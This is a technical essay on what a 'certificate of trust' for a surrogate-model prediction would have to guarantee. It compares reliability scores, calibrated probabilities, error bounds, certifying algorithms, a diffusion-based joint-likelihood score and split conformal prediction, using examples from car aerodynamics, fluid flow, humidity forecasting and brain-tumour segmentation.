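# Certificates of trust for AI predictions: what a verifiable reliability score would need to guarantee

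## What it means to certify a prediction

Engineers and scientists increasingly use trained models to predict what they would otherwise have to simulate or measure, such as the flow of air around a car, the humidity twelve hours from now, or the structure of a protein. Such a model, called a surrogate model, quickly approximates the result of a slow simulation or an experiment. The user usually cannot check the approximation when it arrives, because that would require the simulation or experiment that the model replaces. A certificate for such a prediction is a statement about its error, together with the conditions under which the statement holds and evidence that someone else can check. People use the word "certificate" for rather different things, some of which are much weaker than the word suggests.

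### A pressure field and no time to simulate

Car aerodynamics is a convenient example. To find the drag of a new body shape, engineers solve the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids. These are partial differential equations, which relate the rates at which quantities such as velocity and pressure change in space and time. A computer solves them approximately by dividing the air around the car into small cells, and the more accurate simulations take a lot of computing time. *DrivAerML* (Ashton, Fliessbach and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of 500 variants of a standard research car, with about 160 million cells each. A typical run took around 40 hours on 1,536 processor cores. *PMRT* (2025), which covers training surrogate models for the same task, reports an average of 20 hours on 1,000 cores, with some runs lasting several days.

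*Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (Nerrise, Busch et al., 2026) reports that a surrogate trained on such runs returns the flow field in milliseconds to seconds, and that design engineers go through hundreds of shapes before they settle on one. An engineer cannot run the simulation for every candidate, so she has to decide whether to keep a new shape when all she has is the predicted pressure field. She can use the prediction if its error is small enough, but she does not know how large the error is.

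The error is the gap between the prediction and the ground truth, meaning the correct answer from a trusted simulation or measurement. A simulated ground truth is the output of a model and has its own error. Ashton and colleagues stopped each simulation once its statistical uncertainty had fallen to ±1.5 drag counts (±0.0015 in the drag coefficient). They compared their method with wind-tunnel data for the baseline car and one modification of it, and the results generally agreed closely, with some deviations in the vertical force and in the wake. A certificate guaranteeing agreement to within 0.0005 of the simulated drag coefficient would imply more precision than the simulation has.

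A claim that a prediction is "reliable" has no definite meaning until someone names the tolerance, which is the largest error a user can accept. Any error above the tolerance counts as a large error. The tolerance depends on the use. *Faster by Design* (Thumiger, Bartezzaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a surrogate model that IBM Research built with the racing-car maker Dallara. Dallara set two limits on the drag error in advance, a "usability" threshold and a stricter threshold for replacing the flow simulation. The surrogate's average error met the usability threshold for all twenty parts of the car, but met the replacement threshold for only eighteen.

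The reliability of a prediction also depends on whether the new shape resembles those the model was trained on. Data are in-distribution (ID) if they resemble the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they don't. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to set up a model and the data it is applied to in use. Such a shift can increase error drastically. Nerrise and colleagues took several surrogates trained on the DrivAerML cars and applied them, without adjustment, to other vehicles. One of them, Transolver, had a relative pressure error of 0.042 on its own class of car, 0.733 on sport utility vehicles, and 1.020 on a different collection of ordinary road cars. For comparison, a model that predicted zero pressure everywhere would have an error of exactly 1.

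The shapes explain only part of the error on the SUVs, because the SUV simulations also used a different solver, a different turbulence model, quarter-scale vehicles and a higher air speed. Nerrise and colleagues prove that the gap between average error on old and new data is at most the sum of two terms, one for how far apart the geometries are and one for how much the simulated physics differs. The physics term can't be determined from the shape of the car. In their data, ordinary road cars are closer to the training shapes than a set of simplified test bodies is, yet Transolver's error was larger on the road cars (1.020 against 0.794). An engineer who trusted the surrogate more on familiar-looking cars would have ranked these two cases in the wrong order.

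A model can make large errors even on familiar data. Alkin, Kurle and colleagues (2025), in *AB-UPT for Automotive and Aerospace Applications*, split one collection of SUV simulations at random into training and test cases, so the test cases were in-distribution by construction. Their model still made larger errors on the few estate-type cars with unusually high lift, probably because it had seen few of them in training. An engineer needs to know whether a prediction's error is above their tolerance, and checking whether the input is out-of-distribution is related but doesn't answer that question.

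### Scores, probabilities and bounds

If the software prints a number beside each predicted flow field, the kind of number determines what the engineer can conclude from it.

A certificate may be a reliability score, which is a number computed without the ground truth and intended to indicate how accurate a prediction is. A score need not have a unit, so a value of 7 means nothing until someone compares it with the scores of other predictions. To act on a score, the user has to choose a cut-off and pass the predictions on the good side of it. Two measures of how the cut-off fails are easy to confuse. The false-pass rate is the share of passed predictions that have a large error, and the miss rate is the share of predictions with a large error that pass. If 100 of 1,000 predictions have a large error, and a cut-off passes 800 predictions including 40 of those 100, the false-pass rate is 40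 in 800, or 5%, and the miss rate is 40 in 100, or 40%. An issuer could truthfully advertise the 5% without disclosing that the cut-off passes 40% of the predictions it should stop.

The number may instead be a calibrated probability. If the software gives many predictions a 90% chance of lying within tolerance, and about 90% of them do, its probabilities are calibrated at that level. Unlike a bare score, a calibrated probability is a claim about frequencies, but it applies only to a group of predictions. Among 10,000 designs marked "90%", the engineer should expect about 1,000 predictions to fall outside tolerance, and she can't tell from the number which ones they are. Software can also be calibrated without distinguishing reliable predictions from unreliable ones. If nine tenths of all the model's predictions happen to be within tolerance, the software can achieve calibration by printing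 "90%" beside every one.

A bound limits how far a prediction can be from the truth, for example by stating that the predicted drag coefficient of a shape is within 0.004 of the value the simulation would give. One counterexample refutes a bound, while refuting a probability takes many cases, and a score on its own makes no claim that any case could refute. A bound can be true but too loose to be useful, as when someone proves that a predicted drag coefficient near 0.3 is off by at most 1. An interval that contains the truth in 90% of cases looks like a bound because it has two endpoints, but it is a probability claim.

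### A witness that someone else can check

None of this yet makes a claim verifiable, but computer science has an older and stricter idea that can. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) defines a certifying algorithm as one that returns, with each output, an easily checked proof that no bug has affected that particular output. This proof is called a certificate or witness. The user gives an input x and receives an output y and a witness w. A separate program, the checker, takes all three and accepts them only if w proves that y is a correct output for x.

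Factorisation shows the idea well because finding the factors of a large number is hard and multiplying them is easy. Suppose a program reports that 8,633 is not prime and supplies 89 and 97 as its witness. The user can confirm the claim by multiplying the two numbers, without knowing how the program found them, who wrote it or whether it is full of errors. The multiplication proves only that 8,633 is the product of 89 and 97. If the program had claimed a complete factorisation into primes, the user would also need evidence that 89 and 97 are prime.

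McConnell and colleagues give an example of a witness that completes a partial check. Suppose a program returns 21 as the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462. Two divisions confirm that 21 divides both numbers, but not that it is the largest number that does. The extended form of Euclid's algorithm therefore also returns two integers, here −3 and 7, and the user checks that −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides the left side, so it divides 21 and cannot be larger than 21. McConnell and colleagues insist on this last step because they require the user to be able to see why the witness proves the answer, in addition to having a simple checker.

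Mehlhorn and Näher maintained a software library that included a program for deciding whether a network can be drawn in the plane without crossing lines. The underlying algorithm had been proved correct, and the implementation had passed tests on a small number of networks. In 1993 a researcher sent them a network that the program had reported as impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. They took some days to find the bug. The failure led them to make the program return evidence for either answer. If the answer is yes, it returns a drawing without crossings, and if the answer is no, it returns a part of the network that makes such a drawing impossible.

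The episode also shows that a witness adds to testing by providing evidence about the output in hand. A test compares outputs with known answers on inputs chosen beforehand, so a surrogate's accuracy on a test set does not directly answer the engineer's question about a particular output. As *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) points out, an error in a certifying program's output goes unnoticed only if the checker also fails to catch the invalid witness. Because the checker is small, it can be formally verified, and *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) develops a method for doing so.

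Witnesses rely on assumptions that can be hard to check. Consider a program that searches for the number 7 in a long, supposedly sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. It returns "absent" and, as its witness, the place where 5 comes directly before 9. This proves that 7 is absent only if the list is sorted; otherwise, 7 may be somewhere else. The user could check the order by reading the whole list, but the halving method was meant to avoid that work. Many certificates for predictions rest on a similar assumption, for example that new cases resemble old ones, and checking it can take as much work as the surrogate was supposed to save.

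A surrogate lacks a witness for other reasons too. McConnell and colleagues know of more than a hundred certifying algorithms, and they show that any deterministic program can in principle be given a weak form of certification without much loss of speed. However, their construction starts from a formal proof that the program is correct, and nobody has such a proof for a neural network whose outputs are only approximately right. For such a network, "correct" has to mean "within tolerance", and the witness has to show that the output is close enough to an answer that nobody has computed.

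### Where the phrase comes from, and what to ask

The phrase "certificate of trust" comes from *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) by Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. They observe that deep-learning predictions typically lack a certificate of trustworthiness, and they propose a number, based on how probable the input and the prediction are together, that correlates with the error. They require that the number be computable without the ground truth and that it indicate to the user whether to expect a small error. Raonić and colleagues call their work a "foundational step" towards a verifiable certificate and describe the formula that links the number to the error as heuristic, but in the body of the paper they call the number itself a "certificate".

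By the standard of McConnell and colleagues, that number is a score. Neither requirement involves a witness. An outsider with the same models could recompute the number, which would show that the certificate's issuer had calculated it properly, but not that the prediction is accurate. In the factorisation example, repeating the calculation also shows that the answer is correct, because redoing the multiplication is the proof.

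It therefore helps to put the same four questions to anything that goes by the name of certificate:

1. What does it assert? A ranking, a frequency, a limit on the error, or fitness for a purpose?
2. Over which cases does the assertion hold: this prediction, or an average over many?
3. Under which assumptions, and can the user tell when one of them fails?
4. Who can check it, and what would they need? The independent party that does the checking is the auditor, who may need the data, the model, or only the output.

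Dallara's result for the racing car is a fair test case. The claim is that the average drag error for each part is below a limit fixed in advance, which is better than most such claims. The cases are simulated variants of one car under six driving conditions. An engineer who relies on the result for a new variant assumes that the variant resembles the tested ones and that an average tells her enough about a single design. An auditor would need the surrogate and the held-out simulations to check the claim. The result is quite good evidence for adopting the tool in early design work. It falls short as a certificate for the pressure field on her screen because it gives only an average over the tested cases, which may not represent her design.

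The literature contains four main positions on what a certificate should be. In the view closest to that of Raonić and colleagues, it is a score that tracks the error well enough to warn the user when a prediction is likely to be bad. Statisticians who work on conformal prediction, a method that sets intervals from past cases with known answers, offer a guarantee that holds at a stated rate over many predictions. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026) takes the position closest to certifying algorithms, in which an independent checker proves an error bound for each output of a physics simulation or surrogate, relative to a written statement of the equations and conditions. The fourth position is closer to engineering practice than to mathematics, and treats a certificate as a documented judgement, by people accountable for it, that the model is good enough for one stated use.

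## A score that rises and falls with the error

Some predictions can't be checked against an equation. Raonić and colleagues trained a model to forecast humidity twelve hours ahead from earlier humidity alone, without wind, temperature or pressure. Several futures are compatible with such an input, so a tight error bound for the forecast seems very hard to prove, and the true humidity isn't known until twelve hours later, when it is too late to help. A statistical guarantee would need past cases that resemble the new one, which a forecaster who applies the model to a new continent doesn't have. She can still get a score straight away that tends to be bad when the forecast is bad.

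Such a score can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose an engineer has 300 candidate car shapes but can run only 20 simulations. She can simulate the 20 shapes whose predictions have the worst scores, and as long as score and error are correlated to some degree, she should catch more bad predictions than if she picked 20 shapes at random. She needs only the surrogate's training data, a second network and a fraction of a second per prediction to get the score. This is the best argument for the first position, and the work of Raonić and colleagues is a good test of it because they tried one score on several quite different problems.

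### Computing the score

Their score is an estimate of the joint likelihood, log p(x, y_pred). It measures how densely the training data fill the neighbourhood of the new input x and the surrogate's prediction y_pred, taken together. A high value should go with a small error, so the number falls as the error rises. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the surrogate in the usual way, on pairs of inputs and correct outputs (x, y).
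2. Train a diffusion model on the same kind of pairs. A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise, best known from image generators. Here it receives x and y stacked together, with random noise on top, and has to recover the clean pair. The surrogate plays no part in this step.
3. Run the surrogate on a new input x, and stack x with the prediction y_pred.
4. Use the diffusion model to estimate the probability density of the stacked pair.

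The fourth step needs some explanation. A network that can remove noise from a pair has learned which way to move the pair to make it more typical of the data. Tweedie's formula, a standard result, converts the network's output into s, the gradient of the log density. (Statisticians call s the "score function", which is unrelated to a reliability score.) Raonić and colleagues then solve the probability-flow equation,

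dz/dt = −½ σ_t² s(z, t),

where z is the stacked pair and σ_t is the noise level at time t. The equation carries the pair away from the data until, at time T, it sits in a cloud of Gaussian noise, whose density has a known formula. To recover the density at the starting point, they keep account of how much the flow stretched the space around the pair along the way:

log p₀(z(0)) = log p_T(z(T)) − ∫₀ᵀ ½ σ_t² (∇·s)(z(t), t) dt.

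The divergence, ∇·s, determines how much the flow stretches space locally. Near a tight cluster of training pairs, the flow pushes points apart, so the density is higher at the start than at the end. The integral adds this difference back.

Computing the exact divergence would take too long for a field with thousands of values, so they estimate it with random vectors. They also integrate over the whole interval in a single solver step with only four substeps. This is rough, but it probably matters little to a user who only wants to rank predictions, since every score is computed the same way.

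The diffusion model needs enough training before its scores track the error. On the wave equation, Raonić and colleagues trained it for 500 epochs, or passes through the data. The median log-likelihood stayed close to zero for the first 150 epochs, and the link between score and error became clear only later. The scores hardly changed between epochs 400 and 500. Someone who stopped training too early would still get a score for every prediction, but could infer very little about the error from it.

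### Why the input alone is not enough

Earlier density-based methods mostly looked at the input and raised an alarm when it was unlike the training data. The joint likelihood contains this check and adds another:

log p(x, y_pred) = log p(x) + log p(y_pred | x).

The first term is high when the training data contain many inputs like x. To show why this term matters, Raonić and colleagues trained small networks on data with one negative input for every ten positive ones. For each of four target functions, the error was 3 to 10 times as large on negative inputs as on positive ones.

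The second term depends on how precisely the data determine the output for a given input. To isolate it, they used a function that equals sin(πx/2) for negative x and sin(25πx) for positive x, and drew 5,000 training inputs uniformly between −1 and 1. The training inputs cover both halves equally, so log p(x) does not distinguish them. But the left half contains a quarter of a wave, while the right half contains twelve and a half. The network learned the left half well, but on the right it failed to follow the oscillations and predicted values close to their average.

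On the left, the diffusion model's samples lay close to the curve, so the density there was high. On the right, they spread almost evenly over the whole rectangle between −1 and 1. If the spread were perfectly even, half of the probability would cover an area of 2, giving a density of 0.25 throughout. Any prediction on the right therefore gets a low score, which is a correct warning in this case.

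However, a correct prediction on the right would get the same low score, because the density there is even across outputs. In that region, the score indicates that the problem is hard but not whether a particular answer is wrong. It still helps someone decide where to run simulations.

Raonić and colleagues also offer a mathematical motivation, which they present as an approximate relation:

log ℓ(y*, y_pred) ≤ α log ε − log p(x*, y_pred) + O(ε^β).

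Here ℓ is the loss, or error, on the new case x* with ground truth y*; ε is the average loss over the training distribution; and α and β are positive constants. The last term is a correction that shrinks as ε does. A higher likelihood gives a lower upper bound on the error.

The argument starts from the fact that large losses must be rare when the average loss is small. If the average loss is ε, then losses above ε^α occur with probability at most ε^(1−α). With ε = 0.0001 and α = ½, at most 1% of cases can have a loss above 0.01. The argument then introduces the density and replaces the unknown y* with y_pred, assuming that the log density doesn't change too abruptly between them. It also assumes that the surrogate generalises well on familiar data and that the diffusion model estimates the density well. Raonić and colleagues say that the relation needs empirical checking. The derivation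 also has flaws beyond its stated assumptions, so the evidence for the score has to come from the experiments.

The inequality limits the error when the likelihood is high but allows a small error when the likelihood is low, which suggests that false alarms will be more common than missed errors. This was true for the wave equation, where, with the standard settings, 10.5% of all test predictions were false alarms and 4.0% passed with a large error. The 4.0% is a share of all predictions, so the miss rate among predictions with large errors is higher.

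### Choosing a cut-off

Raonić and colleagues score a small set of cases from the training distribution (32 in the wave experiment) and set the cut-off 1.5 standard deviations below the median score. They accept every new prediction that scores above it. If scores on the training distribution followed a bell curve, this rule would reject about 7% of cases from that distribution. The rule needs no ground truth from the new setting, which is why they call the method "zero-shot".

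They define a large error as one above the 95th percentile of the errors on the same cases. With 32 cases, that percentile depends on the two or three largest errors. It also isn't based on what an engineer can tolerate, although the user can substitute her own tolerance.

The number of cases matters more than the exact form of the rule. With only 4 cases, the rule was conservative and stopped many test predictions, and with 128 it was stable. On the wave equation, Raonić and colleagues tried twelve combinations of score cut-off and error limit. Across these combinations, the cut-off sorted between 77.0% and 87.7% of test predictions correctly, passing those with small errors and stopping those with large ones.

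### Waves, flows, humidity and tumours

The main results also include the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prediction with a large error gets a worse score than a randomly chosen one with a small error. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, the AUROC doesn't depend on the score's cut-off.

| Experiment | Training data | Test data | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
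| Wave equation | 1,000 initial states | A wider range of initial states | 0.855 | 0.936 |
| Navier–Stokes, one family (NS-PwC) | 5,000 flows | Six families of flow | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| Navier–Stokes, mixture (NS-MIX) | 18,000 flows from three families | Six families of flow | 0.947 | 0.992 |
| Humidity (MERRA-2) | South America, 2016–2021 | Four regions, 2023 | 0.956 | 0.992 |
| Brain tumours (BraTS2020) | 190 brains | Four kinds of scan | 0.743 | 0.808 |

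In the wave experiment, each initial state is a sum of many waves. One parameter sets the number of waves in each direction (20 to 28 in training, 16 to 32 in testing), and another sets how quickly the finer ones fade. Because the test range is wider, only some test cases resemble the training data. The lowest scores were mostly for rough states, which had many fine waves that faded slowly, and the surrogate was also least accurate on these.

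The mixed Navier–Stokes experiment is the most convincing of the five. Raonić and colleagues trained the surrogate on three families of starting flow, called Sines, Gauss and Shear Layer, and tested it on these and three others. One of the new families, Brownian, was easy for the surrogate. A randomly selected example had an error of 0.012 and a score of 5.59, which passed the cut-off. Sines was in the training data but was too chaotic for the surrogate to learn from the flows available. A randomly selected example had an error of 0.451 and a score of 4.99, which failed the cut-off. A test that checked only whether a flow's family was in the training data would have rejected the Brownian example and accepted the Sines one.

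For comparison, Raonić and colleagues computed the likelihood of the input alone on the same data, and accuracy fell from 0.947 to 0.404. The Sines flows had the highest input likelihoods despite their large errors. Four other scores computed from the input alone did little better, with accuracies between 0.484 and 0.487. This is strong evidence that a useful score for this problem has to take the prediction into account.

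However, the choice of flows used to set the cut-offs probably helped the joint likelihood. For the mixture, Raonić and colleagues used only Gauss and Shear Layer flows, leaving out the Sines flows on which the surrogate did badly. Someone who knew less about their surrogate might have included all three families, which would have lowered the score's cut-off and let more bad predictions through.

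For humidity, they trained the surrogate on a region over South America and tested it there and in Australia and Oceania, Africa, and Asia. It clearly beat a forecast that humidity would stay the same. Its error was lowest in South America, moderate in Australia and Oceania, and high in Africa and Asia. The scores ranked the regions in the same order, and most Australian forecasts and all African and Asian ones fell below the cut-off. The accuracy of 0.956 is less impressive than it looks, because a user could have rejected the African and Asian forecasts from their coordinates alone. Picking out the bad forecasts within South America would be harder and more useful.

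The tumour experiment comes closest to a use where a missed error could hurt someone. The surrogate marks which pixels of a brain scan belong to a tumour. Raonić and colleagues trained it on one type of MRI scan of fast-growing tumours and tested it on held-out scans of that type, a second type of MRI scan, slow-growing tumours, and slow-growing tumours in side view. They had to add noise to the background of the training scans because without it the score reversed and favoured masks with no tumour.

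Even with the noise, this was the weakest result. Raonić and colleagues looked separately at predictions that were completely wrong, such as an empty mask for a brain with a visible tumour. They write that nearly all such cases fell below the cut-off, but their table gives an accuracy of 0.743 on them, so about a quarter passed. A hospital could use the score to decide which scans a radiologist reads first, but not to leave any scans unread.

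### Other scores from the same experiments

Raonić and colleagues compared the joint likelihood with four other scores that use the same diffusion model. These scores add up properties of the path that the input-prediction pair follows under the probability-flow equation, such as how sharply the path bends. Other researchers had used most of these scores on inputs alone, and the team adapted them to include the prediction.

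The joint likelihood had the best average accuracy, 0.899 against 0.886 for the runner-up. But its lead comes entirely from the Navier–Stokes mixture, where it scored 0.947 and none of the others exceeded 0.789. At least one of the others was more accurate on each of the wave equation, humidity and tumour tasks. Without the mixture, the runner-up would have won by about 0.91 to 0.89. So the evidence for scoring the input and prediction together is much stronger than the evidence for this particular score.

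Raonić and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier to separate large errors from small ones, using 112 test cases with known ground truth. Its average accuracy was only 0.617, even though it used information that the other scores did not. It was a fairly weak baseline, since 112 cases are few for training a network, and in the experiments with several test families they drew those cases from only half the families.

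A more common way to estimate a network's uncertainty is dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each run. The user runs the network several times on the same input and treats a wide spread in the answers as a warning. On the wave equation, plain dropout had an AUROC of 0.642 with 2 runs and 0.526 with 32. More runs should estimate the spread more reliably, so the drop suggests that the spread was only weakly related to the error. Rate-In, a refinement that tunes how much of the network to switch off, reached 0.816. The joint likelihood reached 0.955 on a surrogate trained with dropout for this comparison.

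Plain dropout may be easy to beat here. *Structure-Aware Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Operator PDE Surrogates* (2026) reports that indiscriminate dropout can bias the predictions of neural operators, the family of networks behind many surrogates, and give misleading uncertainty bands. It proposes applying dropout only in the part of the network that first expands the input. In its tests, ensembles (sets of separately trained copies of the model) also located errors more robustly than two of the other methods. Raonić and colleagues did not compare their score with an ensemble or with this restricted dropout.

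The score is quick to compute. With 32 random vectors for the divergence, it took 0.211 seconds per prediction on one consumer graphics card. With 2 vectors it took 0.020 seconds, and the AUROC was practically unchanged (0.937 against 0.936). Training the diffusion model takes more computation, because the model is about as big as the surrogate or bigger, but it is done only once. For the wave equation, the diffusion model has 22.2 million parameters and the surrogate has 21.8 million. For humidity, the figures are 69.3 million and 41.8 million.

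An issuer can use one diffusion model to score several surrogates for the same task. Raonić and colleagues did this for three further surrogate designs, and in each case low scores went with large errors. But the scores were not comparable between designs. One design had higher scores than two others and also larger errors, so a buyer can't use the score to choose between competing products.

All of these experiments used two-dimensional fields or slices. The car simulations of Ashton and colleagues are three-dimensional and have far more cells, so building a diffusion model of the joint density at that resolution would take much more work. The engineer with the pressure field would probably have to score a coarser version of it, and she would need to test again whether the score followed the error.

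### From a score to an error estimate

To turn a score into an expected error, Raonić and colleagues collect about 64 cases from the test distribution for which they know the ground truth, and fit the curve

error = a · exp(−b · score) + c.

The exponential shape follows from the heuristic inequality, in which the logarithm of the upper bound on the error falls as the log-likelihood rises. The constants a, b and c are fitted to 64 cases for humidity, 16 from each region, and to 66 for the mixed flows, 11 from each of six families. A band extends on either side of the curve by the 75th percentile of the cases' distances from it, so about a quarter of the cases used for the fit fall outside the band.

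The fit worked well in two examples from the wave equation. One prediction had an estimated error of 0.10 ± 0.02 and an actual error of 0.097, and another had an estimate of 0.21 ± 0.02 and an actual error of 0.227. The estimate was less accurate for one Sines flow in the mixed-flow experiment, where it was 0.578 ± 0.022 and the actual error was 0.451, a gap nearly six times the stated margin. The band has the same width everywhere, and most of the families in that experiment had small errors, so it was far too narrow for the hardest one. The estimate still led to the right decision, since an error of either size is much too large, but the ± 0.022 greatly overstated its precision.

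The fit also gives up the method's main attraction, because it needs ground truth from the setting where the user means to apply the surrogate. In weather forecasting this is easy to get, since the true humidity becomes available every day. For the car engineer, 64 new simulations like those of Ashton and colleagues would take nearly four million core-hours. She could instead fit the curve to cases from the training distribution, as Raonić and colleagues also tried for the wave equation and one family of flows. This can help her find the hardest of the familiar cases, but it provides no evidence that the curve holds for unfamiliar ones.

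### Rival scores in 2026

When the governing equation is known, an engineer can get a more direct warning of error by putting the prediction into the equation and measuring what is left over, called the residual. Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026) did this in *NeuroForge* for airflow around aircraft wing sections, using a time-averaged form of the Navier–Stokes equations. For Transolver, one of the networks that Nerrise and colleagues tested on cars, the rank correlation between residual and error was 0.61, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. For two other networks it was about 0.40 and 0.85, though Jabbary and Ghanavati note that the higher figure partly reflects widely spread errors, which are easy to rank.

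In their results, a user who ranks predictions by the residual alone and rejects the worst 10% gets about 67% of the error reduction she would get by rejecting the 10% with the largest errors. Combining the residual with the disagreement within an ensemble raises this to about 91%. The residual can't replace a bound, because even the reference simulation doesn't satisfy the equation exactly on the grid they used. The humidity forecast and the tumour scans have no residual, so the joint likelihood is clearly useful there.

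Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, rely even more heavily on the equation. They study elliptic equations, which describe steady states such as the temperature in a solid, and split the error exactly into two parts. One depends on how well the model approximates each spatial frequency, and the other on how much weight the new input gives those frequencies. In four controlled experiments, the resulting quantity consistently predicted the error, including on inputs with frequencies outside the training band. This decomposition comes closer to explaining the error than a likelihood does, but it applies to a much narrower class of problems.

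Ensembles, which need no equation, remain the obvious alternative. A user trains several copies of the surrogate from different random starts and treats their disagreement as a warning. Yen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators*, found that ensembles can describe a model's overall error reliably but still give unreliable error estimates for individual inputs. *Structure-preserving variational neural fields* (2026) adds that disagreement does not itself measure distance from the training data, though it can correlate with error on unfamiliar cases. All the copies learn from the same data, so they may well make the same mistake, leaving no disagreement to warn the user.

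Another approach is to look at which changes in the input matter to the surrogate. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, combine the gradient of the log density, which a diffusion model can supply, with the derivatives of the predictor f:

Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x).

Under mild conditions this quantity averages to zero over the training distribution, so a nonzero average on new data indicates a shift. It responds mainly to shifts in directions that change the model's output. In a test that applied the same kind of controlled shift in different directions, both the prediction error and this score varied strongly with direction, while a score based on input density stayed nearly constant. However, if a surrogate has wrongly learned to ignore something that affects the true answer, a shift in it would raise the error without changing the score. Kozyra and Reinert tested the method on synthetic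 data and images, and *SCOPED* (Barkley et al., 2026) applies a fast diffusion-based score to vision and robot control. Neither paper provides evidence about physical fields.

The most discouraging evidence comes from materials science. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested fifteen existing methods for recognising unfamiliar materials on networks that predict properties such as stiffness from a material's crystal structure. They held out whole groups, such as all carbides or all cubic crystals, and covered 264 combinations of property, network and group. The best method had an average AUROC of 0.531, barely better than guessing.

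Unlike the AUROC of Raonić and colleagues, that figure measures whether a method can tell that a material belongs to the held-out group, regardless of the error. In 111 of the 264 combinations, the networks' average error was no larger on the held-out group than on familiar materials, so a score that tracked the error perfectly need not have separated the two. Where the error was larger on the held-out group, the methods based on distance or density did better as the gap widened.

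Yu and colleagues also ran a more direct test against errors, which discards the predictions with the worst scores. On a scale where discarding at random gets 0 and discarding the predictions with the largest errors gets 1, the fifteen methods' averages ranged from 0.14 to 0.37. All fifteen work from the network's internal representation of the material, and none estimates the joint likelihood of the material and its predicted property. The benchmark therefore doesn't rule out the joint likelihood as a score, but it is a good reason to test that score on materials before assuming that its success on flows and humidity carries over.

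## A guarantee that holds over many predictions

A score that works well on flows and humidity may fail on crystals, and a user can't tell from the score alone whether it works on her problem. She can set aside some cases with known answers (a calibration set) and count how often the score is misleading. Conformal prediction turns such counts into a guarantee with a stated error rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes it as a way to convert any heuristic measure of uncertainty, from any model, into a rigorous one.

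The method is attractive because it doesn't require a governing equation, a well-trained network or a bell-shaped distribution of errors. If the surrogate is poor, the guarantee still holds, but the intervals are wide. This may be the only guarantee available for the humidity forecast. However, the user has to make an assumption about how the calibration cases relate to the new one.

### Exchangeability

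The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally probable. If someone shuffled them, nobody could tell from their values which case was new.

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Exchangeable cases can also depend on each other. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives an example with two values, each 0 or 1. The pairs (0,1) and (1,0) have probability 3/8 each, and the pairs (0,0) and (1,1) have probability 1/8 each. If the first value is 0, the second is three times as likely to be 1 as 0, but the values are still exchangeable because swapping them changes no probability.

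The car engineer satisfies the assumption if she picks her calibration shapes at random from the same pool of candidates as the new shape. She violates it if she calibrates on ordinary cars and then predicts the flow around an SUV. A weighted version of the method can correct for some shifts like this. She also violates the assumption if she trains the surrogate on the calibration cases, because its errors on them will tend to be smaller than its errors on new shapes.

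### Ninety-nine errors in order

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues described in 2002. For a single number such as the drag coefficient, it has four steps:

1. Train the surrogate f, and then leave it unchanged.
2. Compute the error |y − f(x)| on each of n calibration cases.
3. Sort the errors and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest, q. Here α is the share of intervals that the user allows to miss the truth, and the brackets mean rounding up.
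4. For a new input x, report the interval f(x) ± q.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the rule selects the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.004, the engineer reports every new drag coefficient as the predicted value ± 0.004.

The guarantee follows from ranking the new shape's unknown error together with the 99 known ones. Exchangeability makes the new error equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. When it is, at least ten calibration errors are larger, so it is below the 90th smallest calibration error and the interval contains the true value. This reasoning doesn't depend on the network or the physics. In general, the coverage is at least 1−α, and if no two errors are equal, it is at most 1−α + 1/(n+1).

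The calibration set can be small, but a 90% interval requires at least 9 cases and a 99% interval at least 99. With only eight cases and a target of 90%, the rule would use the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the only valid interval is infinitely wide.

So far every shape gets the same interval width, however difficult it is. The engineer can use a reliability score to adjust the width for each shape. Suppose the score has been converted into a rough estimate u(x) of the error. The engineer divides each calibration error by its estimate, takes the 90th smallest ratio as q, and reports f(x) ± q·u(x). If q is 1.8, a shape with an estimated error of 0.002 gets ± 0.0036, and one with an estimated error of 0.010 gets ± 0.018. The rank argument applies to the ratios just as it did to the errors. If u(x) is random noise, coverage is still 90%, but the widths are unrelated to the difficulty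 of the shapes.

Raonić and colleagues came close to this. They fitted a curve from score to error on 64 humidity forecasts and drew a band around it at the 75th percentile of the forecasts' distances from the curve. But they used the same 64 cases for both, so the band carries no guarantee. If they had fitted the curve to a random half of the cases and used the other 32 to set the band, a band at the 25th smallest distance would have guaranteed at least 75% coverage for further forecasts drawn from the same mix of regions. The main drawback would have been a less precise curve.

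### Lucky and unlucky calibration sets

The 90% is an average over both calibration sets and new cases. An engineer usually calibrates once and then uses the same q for months, so she wants to know the coverage her own calibration set gives.

For independent cases, Vovk published the exact distribution of the interval's coverage in 2012. If ties have probability zero, the share of all possible errors that are smaller than a given calibration error is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the errors. The interval's coverage is this share for q, the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration errors. It is therefore the 90th smallest of 99 independent uniform random numbers, which follows the Beta(90, 10) distribution. In general, when q is the k-th smallest of n errors, the coverage follows Beta(k, n+1−k).

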